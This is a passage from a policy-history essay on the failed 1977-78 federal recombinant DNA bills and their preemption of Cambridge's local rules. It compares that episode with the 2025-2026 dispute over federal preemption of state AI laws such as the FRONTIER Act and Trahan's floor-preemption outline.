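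Kennedy had introduced the bill for the administration but wanted to change it. He asked witnesses to consider a regulatory commission with a majority from outside biomedical research. By the summer, the Senate bill provided for an 11-member national commission with its own inspectors, as Sullivan reported in the New York Times article *Legislating the Laboratories*. Six of the members had to be people who had never worked professionally in biological research.

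### The House bills

Representative Paul Rogers of Florida, who chaired the House health subcommittee, introduced H.R. 7897 on June 20, 1977. His bill left regulation to HEW, with a 17-member advisory committee, and let local biohazards committees carry out inspections. It also protected research designs and protocols from public disclosure (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recombinant DNA Act*, 1977). HEW's patent lawyer had complained that S. 1217 lacked such protection.

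H.R. 7897 restricted local law more than S. 1217 did. It required a local rule to be both stricter than the federal one and "necessary to protect health or the environment," as Zimmerman explained in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memorandum he wrote for Rogers's subcommittee in early 1978.

Neither bill reached a floor vote in 1977. Over the winter, Zimmerman and others worked out a simpler bill, which Rogers sponsored with Harley Staggers of West Virginia, the chairman of the House Commerce Committee. It would have extended the containment and experimental rules in the Guidelines to everyone for two years while a commission studied long-term policy. It would have let HEW inspect laboratories, suspend its grants, impose a $5,000 civil penalty or seek an injunction. Its preemption clause was nearly identical to the one in H.R. 7897.

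The Commerce Committee approved the bill in mid-March 1978, but opponents of the preemption clause were angry about how it handled the vote. According to Chira's *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*, a lobbyist for Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, said Staggers had called a voice vote and ignored a Republican member's request for a roll call. A consultant for Harvard, which supported the clause, thought Staggers had not heard the request. An aide to one of the opponents believed Staggers had enough proxy votes to win anyway. Six members signed dissenting views in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Recombinant DNA act* (1978), and four of them, including Ottinger and Henry Waxman, had cosponsored H.R. 7897.

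Sources disagree about what the committee had approved. *Local Control of Recombinant DNA Research* (1978), a law journal article, quotes a description of the bill as one that would "bar states and localities from setting their own standards." The article contrasts this with a version that a House science subcommittee approved two weeks later, which allowed stricter state rules where they were "necessary" to protect local health. But according to Zimmerman's memorandum and a committee staff member quoted by Chira, the Commerce bill also had the "necessary" test. The notes to *Local Control of Recombinant DNA Research* apparently trace the word "bar" to a Boston Globe story, so it was probably a reporter's shorthand. The two committees also published their reports as parts of one document, which suggests they were working on the same bill.

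### What would have survived in Cambridge

Cambridge banned every experiment that the Guidelines classed as more hazardous than P3 plus EK2. The proposals would have treated that ban very differently.

| Proposal | Test for a stricter local rule | Cambridge's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Interagency committee, March 1977 | None; national standards only | Falls |
| S. 1217 as introduced, April 1977 | At least as strict as the federal rule | Survives, if the city applies |
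| H.R. 7897, June 1977 | Stricter, and necessary to protect health or the environment | Probably falls |
| House Commerce bill, March 1978 | Nearly the same as H.R. 7897 | Probably falls |
| House science subcommittee, spring 1978 | Necessary to protect local health | Probably falls |
| Senate bill, March 1978 | No preemption clause | Survives |

Under S. 1217, the secretary of HEW would only have had to compare Cambridge's rule with NIH's, and the city would not have had to defend its reasons. NIH allowed some experiments in a P4 laboratory that Cambridge banned entirely, so the Cambridge rule was stricter and would have qualified for an exemption.

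Under the House bills, Cambridge would have had to show that its residents were still at risk from experiments that NIH had already decided were safe enough in a P4 laboratory. The Review Board could not have helped much, because the city had asked it about P3 research. Alfred Vellucci's argument that a crowded city was the wrong place for dangerous work might have helped, but the city would have had to make it to the secretary of HEW, whose own department had written the Guidelines.

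The House bill would also have affected Cambridge's second local review, which covered experiments that NIH moved to a lower level of containment. Zimmerman explained that the drafters had deliberately kept the definition of recombinant DNA broad, because states and cities could have freely regulated any harmless experiments that the law left out. The drafters put exemptions in the Guidelines instead, so that preemption would also cover the exempted work. A city that wanted to keep controls on an experiment after NIH had dropped them would have had to prove that they were necessary. This might have mattered more to Cambridge's laboratories than the P4 ban, because NIH was about to relax many of its rules.

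### The case for national standards

Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, heard within days that S. 1217 had weakened the interagency committee's position on preemption. In an April 8 letter to Kennedy, Lederberg (1977) warned that if every locality reopened the debate, the safety standard would never be settled and researchers would not know what the law required. He also complained that local debates had taken up issues unrelated to protecting the public from infection.

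Lederberg accepted that the federal government should not override local police powers without a compelling reason. As a compromise, he proposed that federal law control hazards that might affect the whole nation and that local law be allowed to address circumstances that placed "a special burden" on local residents. An epidemic would be a national hazard, so federal law would have overridden Cambridge's ban unless the city could show a special burden. Lederberg did not say what would count as one, and a dense city could plausibly have claimed that it faced more danger than a remote site. The two sides would then have argued again over whether the local rule was justified.

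Maxine Singer, the NIH biochemist who had brought the Guidelines to the first Cambridge hearing, also argued that only national standards could protect the public without subjecting scientists to burdensome reviews that varied from place to place. She objected to widely differing rules but did not object to lay reviewers. In the same statement to the House Committee on Science and Technology, she praised the Cambridge board and predicted that people would judge future public reviews against its standard.

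Fredrickson's main argument was that the hazards could cross city borders. That is a good reason for federal minimum safety standards, since a careless laboratory in one town could endanger the next. It is a much weaker reason to prevent cities from setting stricter rules, because a ban in Cambridge did not put anyone in Somerville at greater risk.

Supporters of a ceiling had a better argument, which was that researchers could move. A Washington Post editorial that HEW circulated with S. 1217 warned that very strict local rules could drive scientists to more welcoming towns or, at worst, underground. It also pointed out that local governments lacked the federal government's expertise, and that Congress had insisted on preemption even for the amount of meat in a package of bacon. Harvard's lobbyists argued that scientists should be able to choose a university without considering local regulations.

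### The case for local authority

When Kennedy introduced S. 1217, he told the Senate that responsibility for weighing the risks and benefits of the research belonged to the public, including people outside science. In 1978 the Harvard Crimson described him as a strong supporter of local governments' right to enforce stricter rules. A White House adviser told the newspaper that Cambridge had found a livable compromise and "we'd hate to override the work of the community," but added that the administration might accept a moderate override.

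Cambridge's experience also weakened Lederberg's warning about endless debate. The city had passed its ordinance two months before he wrote, and its scientists knew what it required, even if many of them disliked it. His warning was more plausible for places that had not yet decided.

*Local Control of Recombinant DNA Research* objected to the "necessary" test because courts usually took the word to require strict proof of significant harm. A town might then have to wait for an accident before it could adopt a stricter rule. This was a serious problem for recombinant DNA, where the case for precautions rested on a danger nobody had observed. If HEW and the courts had read the word that way, the test would have come close to the absolute bar that the Boston Globe apparently described. A more generous reading was possible, but a city would not have known which reading applied until it had passed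 a rule and defended it.

### Why no bill passed

Scientists' lobbying did the most damage to S. 1217. In the summer of 1977, Sullivan reported, 277 participants in two Gordon Research Conferences, annual meetings of leading researchers, signed protests against the proposed legislation. Leaders of more than two dozen scientific societies backed a common set of principles for any bill, and one of their main objections to Kennedy's version was the new commission. Some critics compared it to the Soviet suppression of genetics under Stalin. Sullivan thought the comparison questionable because the Soviet authorities had ruled on scientific truth, whereas the U.S. government was trying to decide what was safe.

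Universities also lobbied, but many of them wanted a bill, as long as it overrode local rules. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 institutions. According to The Harvard Crimson, Harvard withdrew its support from Rogers's original bill when an amendment softened the preemption clause. Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Congressional staff found procedural errors in the draft, and Rogers produced the version that the committee approved, which restored the strong clause.

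New evidence about the hazards helped the scientists. At the March 1977 hearing, Ottinger had pressed Fredrickson for the odds that the research would produce a damaging strain, and Fredrickson guessed that they might be one in a million. In July, NIH received a report on a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, about K12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in most of the work. The workshop's participants, about 50 in all, had agreed unanimously that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K12 into an epidemic pathogen. Tests on human volunteers, described at the workshop, supported the view that the bacteria could not establish themselves outside the laboratory.

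The Falmouth finding covered only one host and one kind of danger. Jonathan King, the MIT biologist who had spoken against the Guidelines in Cambridge, complained in 1978 that NIH still had no program to determine how dangerous the experiments were. But the finding made it harder to argue that Congress had to act quickly. By then, Sullivan wrote, several of the scientists who had first raised the alarm believed the work could be done safely.

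Breaches of the rules, however, added to the pressure for regulation. In November 1977 Senator Adlai Stevenson III of Illinois questioned biologists from the University of California, San Francisco, who had copied the insulin gene using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They had destroyed the material and started again. Stevenson warned them that if regulation followed, they would have brought it on their colleagues.

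Zimmerman thought the 1977 bills failed partly because they were too detailed. Each administrative provision gave someone a reason to object, and many amendments slowed the bills in committee. The 1978 bill removed much of that detail, and Fredrickson personally endorsed it. Zimmerman expected only the preemption section to draw intense debate, with university administrations lobbying for preemption and environmental groups lobbying against it.

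The new Senate bill, introduced on March 1, 1978, had no clause preempting local laws, and the Senate waited to see what the House would do. The House committees approved a strong preemption clause, but the bill never became law. Congressional aides said in June that the Senate would probably not pass a bill without some form of preemption, which Kennedy opposed. Harvard would not accept a bill without a strong preemption clause.

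Historians usually say that Kennedy withdrew his support for S. 1217 in September 1977. The date is hard to establish from documents of the time, but they are consistent with it. His committee reported the bill that July, the Senate never voted on it, and a different bill had replaced it by March 1978. In June 1978 The Harvard Crimson reported a rumor that he might withdraw the Senate bill "altogether," but this referred to the newer bill. He was certainly looking for an alternative to legislation by late May of that year, when he and Stevenson asked Califano to impose the Guidelines on everyone under section 361. HEW replied that this might exceed the secretary's authority and that it preferred new legislation.

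NIH relaxed the Guidelines too late to explain the stalemate. In the spring of 1978 it was proposing to lower the containment required for work with certain viruses and to let local biohazards committees give experiments preliminary approval before NIH reviewed them. King said Fredrickson wanted the changes in place before Congress acted. An NIH spokesman denied any political motive and said the proposals predated the bills then before Congress. NIH issued the revised Guidelines in December, two months after Congress adjourned and the bills died. The expected changes may have made legislation seem less urgent in 1978, but their larger effect was to leave Congress little reason to try again in 1979.

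Opposition from scientists, strengthened by the Falmouth finding, stopped Kennedy's proposed commission in 1977. The simpler bill of 1978 answered many of their objections, leaving the dispute over preemption as the main obstacle. As fear of the research declined, neither side had much reason to compromise.

### What remained without a federal law

The local and state laws stayed in force, and other places remained free to add their own. Where no such law applied, a company without federal funding could still legally ignore the Guidelines, but few seem to have wanted to. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association had adopted them as its standard for safe research by March 1977. That summer, every company that the trade magazine Chemical & Engineering News contacted said it was following them voluntarily, according to an article enclosed with the *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman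 J. Letker* (1977). The companies were describing their own conduct, and no federal inspector had the authority to check their claims.

Congress's failure to act also left open whether other federal laws or programs might limit what a city could do. The 1985 Arthur D. Little decision, on Cambridge's toxic chemicals ban, favored the city on this question. The decision did not concern recombinant DNA or bind courts in other states, but a private biotechnology company challenging Cambridge's recombinant DNA ordinance would probably have had a weaker case than Arthur D. Little, because Arthur D. Little was working for the federal government.

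## How the precedent is used in the debate over state AI laws

Congress is again considering a national law that would displace rules the states adopted first, this time for artificial intelligence (AI). People seldom mention the recombinant DNA laws in this debate, and most who do are arguing for public participation in science rather than for or against preemption.

### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

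Most state AI laws regulate particular uses of the technology. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 AI laws, according to a New York University count cited in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025), Fu and Phillips-Robins's survey of past preemption laws for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Twenty-two states prohibited using AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure.

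A few states also regulate the companies that develop AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went furthest. It would have required developers to document their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, health care or education. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued, but the state rewrote the law before any court ruled. In May 2026 the governor signed a milder version based on notice requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover only developers of the most advanced models, called frontier models, and deal mainly with catastrophic risks.

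In 2025 supporters of preemption added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, they renamed it a "temporary pause" during the negotiations, shortened it to five years and tied it to federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that by November House Republican leaders were considering putting preemption in the annual defense bill.

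President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal regulation preempts laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

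Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act. The draft combined new rules for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on June 4. On July 23 they introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

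On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill with "floor preemption," which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal law. The full text was still unavailable at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, as Smith and co-authors (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, so any bill not passed by then will have to start again under new leadership.

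### Who cites the recombinant DNA laws

Fu and Phillips-Robins draw on aviation, car emissions, food labels, genetically modified food, medicines and nuclear power in their Carnegie survey, where a reader might most expect to find the recombinant DNA laws. They do not discuss Cambridge or the bills of 1977 and 1978, probably because they were mainly studying cases in which Congress did preempt state law. Their survey therefore provides little evidence about what happens when Congress tries to preempt state law and fails.

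Writers who compare AI with the biology of the 1970s often focus on the Asilomar conference and leave out the local laws. For example, Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* discusses the scientists' voluntary pause, the conference and the NIH Guidelines but mentions no local law.

The people who do cite Cambridge mostly admire its Review Board. "Recombining Representation," a 2026 essay in *Science* by the historian of science Luis Campos, discusses the 1976 hearings and who gets a say in a powerful technology. In Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, Campos says that readers "might have AI going through their heads." Michael John Gorman, the director of the MIT Museum, went further in an op-ed for the *Observer* that July. Its title called the episode a "forgotten blueprint" for AI governance (MIT STS, *Michael John Gorman Publishes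 Op-Ed in the Observer*, 2026). Gorman argued that Cambridge had found a path between reckless acceleration and prohibition, and that "it runs through the public rather than around it" (quoted in MIT News).

The op-ed grew out of a symposium held at the museum on June 12, 2026, to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the hearings. The speakers included Campos, Robin Scheffler and David Clem, the former councillor who had questioned Maxine Singer (Hadley 2026, *MIT STS Symposium for the 50th Anniversary of the Cambridge Recombinant DNA*). The organizers promised to carry the discussion from the 1970s to "current conversations around AI and synthetic biology" (Cambridge USA, *Existential Risk, Emerging Technology, and Democracy*).

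These arguments about participation don't settle whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. A state legislature can regulate AI without consulting a citizens' panel, and a federal agency could appoint such a panel. Edward Kennedy's proposed commission would have given lay people a say at the national level.

Scheffler's work bears more directly on whether state rules do economic damage. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), Scheffler says that the idea that regulation can anchor an industry has little place in economic theory, but that it did so in Cambridge. The article does not mention AI, and Scheffler's findings do not clearly favor either side of the preemption dispute, because supporters of a single federal standard also promise companies certainty.

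Christopher Caine, who heads a business nonprofit, and David Beier, a venture capitalist and former Genentech executive, come closest to using the episode to argue against central control. In *What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI*, published in The Hill in 2023, they warned against "overregulation and excessive centralization of AI rules." They write that "sensible people at leading universities" proposed restrictions on Cambridge's biotech laboratories that were almost identical to those on nuclear weapons research. They say biotechnology later succeeded in Massachusetts largely because Kennedy stepped in "to prevent regulatory excess."

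The record contradicts most of this. A panel of residents wrote the Cambridge restrictions, and some leading university scientists complained about them. The core of the ordinance was the NIH Guidelines, which let researchers work in a converted university laboratory, so the comparison with nuclear weapons is badly exaggerated. Kennedy's opposition to preemption helped block the 1978 bills, so he did contribute to there being less federal regulation, but he wanted federal rules for every laboratory and freedom for cities to be stricter.

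Caine and Beier wanted Congress and the executive branch to build a national system with advice from the private sector, so they were not defending state authority.

### The argument from precedent

The recombinant DNA laws could support an argument that Congress should leave state AI laws in place, but no legislator, trade group or litigant seems to have set it out in full. The argument would be roughly that local rules on recombinant DNA filled a gap in federal law without driving the industry away, that Congress did no lasting harm by failing to override them, and that AI resembles recombinant DNA in the ways that matter.

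The claim about the federal gap is the easiest to defend. The NIH Guidelines did not bind private companies until several cities and two states passed laws requiring companies there to follow them. These laws began to matter when companies arrived with plans for manufacturing, as Biogen found when Cambridge asked about its waste. Before then, a skeptic could answer, the gap was mostly theoretical, since companies said they were following the Guidelines anyway and officials did little under the new laws. State laws on frontier models fill a similar gap today, because Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act or anything like it. This gives states a good reason to act now, but it does not show that their laws should survive once Congress has acted.

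The evidence that local rules did not drive industry away comes mainly from Cambridge, where companies had an unusually strong reason to stay near Harvard and MIT. Genentech and Cetus looked for more lenient towns in California. A defender of state AI laws can concede both points and still argue that the industry grew alongside strict rules.

The growth of biotechnology in Cambridge is evidence against the fear that local rules drive companies away, but that fear matters less for AI. The Cambridge ordinance covered only work done in Cambridge, so Walter Gilbert could escape it by running experiments in Britain. A state can write an AI law to cover any company that offers a model to its residents, wherever the company has its offices. Industry groups therefore talk more about cost and delay. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that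 preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. Cambridge's experience cannot refute this estimate, because state rules could slow adoption across the country without causing any company to move.

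Scheffler's explanation of why the rules helped is also hard to apply to state AI laws. Local approval reassured banks that were lending for laboratory buildings, but a state law on AI models gives lenders no such assurance.

Whether Congress's inaction did lasting harm depends on whether one means harm to the public or to scientists. The public safety record is good. Cambridge Day reports that nobody anywhere has linked a public health crisis to the research. Scientists had more to complain about. According to Distillations, Paul Berg told a senator in 1977 that the policy fight had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for many researchers. But Berg was describing the whole controversy, including the debate in Congress, and a preemption law would have ended only part of it.

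A more serious objection is that the country was lucky. Congress left private laboratories outside federal enforcement, and the danger then turned out to be small. If the engineered bacteria had been dangerous, most of the country would have had only the companies' word that they were following the rules. Defenders of local authority can fairly reply that a federal minimum would have solved this problem without overriding Cambridge's law. That reply supports a federal minimum, but it gives little support to those who want Congress to leave AI entirely to the states.

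### How far AI resembles recombinant DNA

The most obvious difference is that a laboratory is in one city, while people use an AI model everywhere. Cambridge's ban on P4 work had no effect on a laboratory in Somerville. If California told a company how to test a model before release, the company would probably make the same changes for customers in Ohio, since training a separate model for each state would be very expensive. Fu and Phillips-Robins consider model development the strongest case for federal regulation for similar reasons, namely that the products are much alike and most of the cost comes before a product has any customers.

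Supporters of preemption therefore have a better argument than they had in 1977. They can argue that one large state might set policy for the whole country, which they could not plausibly have argued about Cambridge. But this argument applies only to rules for developers. A law against deceptive political advertising in a state's own elections, for example, is at least as local as a rule about a laboratory.

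Car emissions rules are a closer precedent for the developer laws. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and manufacturers asked for a national standard once New York and Pennsylvania considered their own. In 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules but let California seek a waiver, and the industry adapted to two standards. States that go much further risk the fate of Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food, which had been in force for less than a month when President Obama signed a bill that replaced it with a far weaker federal rule.

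The early recombinant DNA laws also shared a technical standard, the NIH Guidelines. State AI laws had no comparable federal document to copy.

The frontier laws come closest to the older pattern. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (July 2026), calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "closely related." Fu and Phillips-Robins found in 2025 that the frontier bills then before three states would impose largely similar transparency duties and whistleblower protections. One exception was that the New York bill at that stage would also have barred releasing models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents.

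SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework, as long as it explains how it applies national and international standards. A developer could probably publish one framework for all three states, much as a drug company could have used one laboratory protocol in 1978. But the Guidelines specified the containment that each kind of experiment needed. The frontier laws have no equivalent list, and they are easier to comply with in several states at once partly because they require less.

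State AI laws beyond the frontier laws are far more numerous and varied. Cambridge Day counts eight other cities and two states that followed Cambridge, more places than the Office of Technology Assessment listed in 1981, perhaps because it includes later ordinances. The CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills. It opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad law that the governor signed in 2026, arguing that it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment." Totals like these exaggerate the conflict, since they can include laws that set up study groups or fund research. In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that the feared chaos had not arrived. Colorado's retreat since then supports their conclusion, but Connecticut's law gives the industry a new example to cite.

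### What happened to the fears

Fear of recombinant DNA declined quickly after the Falmouth workshop, so a standoff in Congress cost little.

Concern about AI has moved in the other direction, at least on cybersecurity. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the Trump administration dismissed concerns about national security risks for months, then changed its tone when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, considers the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks its preemption of state law would make it harmful on balance.

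Growing danger strengthens the case for a federal law, since relying on voluntary compliance is riskier than it was in 1978. It also makes a federal ceiling on state rules riskier, because states could not adopt stricter rules if Congress's rules were too weak. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, has a related weakness because it lets a Commerce Department official raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. The official could update the safety requirements each year, but extending them to models trained with less computing would take a new act of Congress. The Cambridge ordinance was instead biased toward stricter rules.

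### What Congress would put in place of state law

The 1977 bills paired preemption with federal regulation of laboratories. According to LawAI, the 2025 moratorium would instead have "virtually eliminated targeted state AI regulation and replaced it with nothing." Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress typically supplies a federal rule when it displaces state ones, and they cite a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not forbid states to legislate unless it also regulates private conduct.

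The proposals of 2026 look much more like those of the 1970s.

| Proposal | New federal duties for companies | Stricter state laws | Closest 1970s proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-law moratorium, 2025 | None | Most become unenforceable | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Transparency, incident reports, outside verification, whistleblower protection | Barred for three years if they concern AI development | Interagency committee's national standards |
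| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Published safety frameworks, audits, incident reports, outside verification | New developer duties barred in three areas | Interagency committee's national standards, but narrower |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | A rewritten FRONTIER Act | Survive if more protective | S. 1217 |

Sources disagree about whether the June draft would have overridden the frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says it would not, while *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, says it could. DLA Piper's reading is more plausible, because Trahan's office said in July that the equivalent clause in the FRONTIER Act was aimed at exactly this kind of law.

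Objections to federal preemption also resemble those of the 1970s. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." In May 1977, Alfred Vellucci complained that the bills before Congress might "put the cities and towns out of business," according to Dahl's *Senate DNA Bill Draws Vellucci Ire*.

Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that Congress will not override state AI laws without support from both parties. The 1970s dispute suggests how such a compromise can fail, because a weak preemption clause lost Harvard's support and a strong one lost Kennedy's. Trahan's floor could lose the technology companies' support in the same way. The CCIA was not among the nine organizations that her office quoted praising the original FRONTIER Act, and a floor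 would give the industry less than that bill did.

A floor also requires someone to decide which state laws are more protective, a question that Broadband Breakfast raises about Trahan's outline. Under S. 1217, the secretary of HEW could have made that comparison fairly easily, at least for Cambridge's ban on P4 work, but AI laws have no scale like P1 to P4. A state might require developers to report incidents sooner than federal law does, but apply the rule to fewer companies. An official who compared the two laws as a whole might strike down the state's deadline, while one who compared them clause by clause would probably uphold it.
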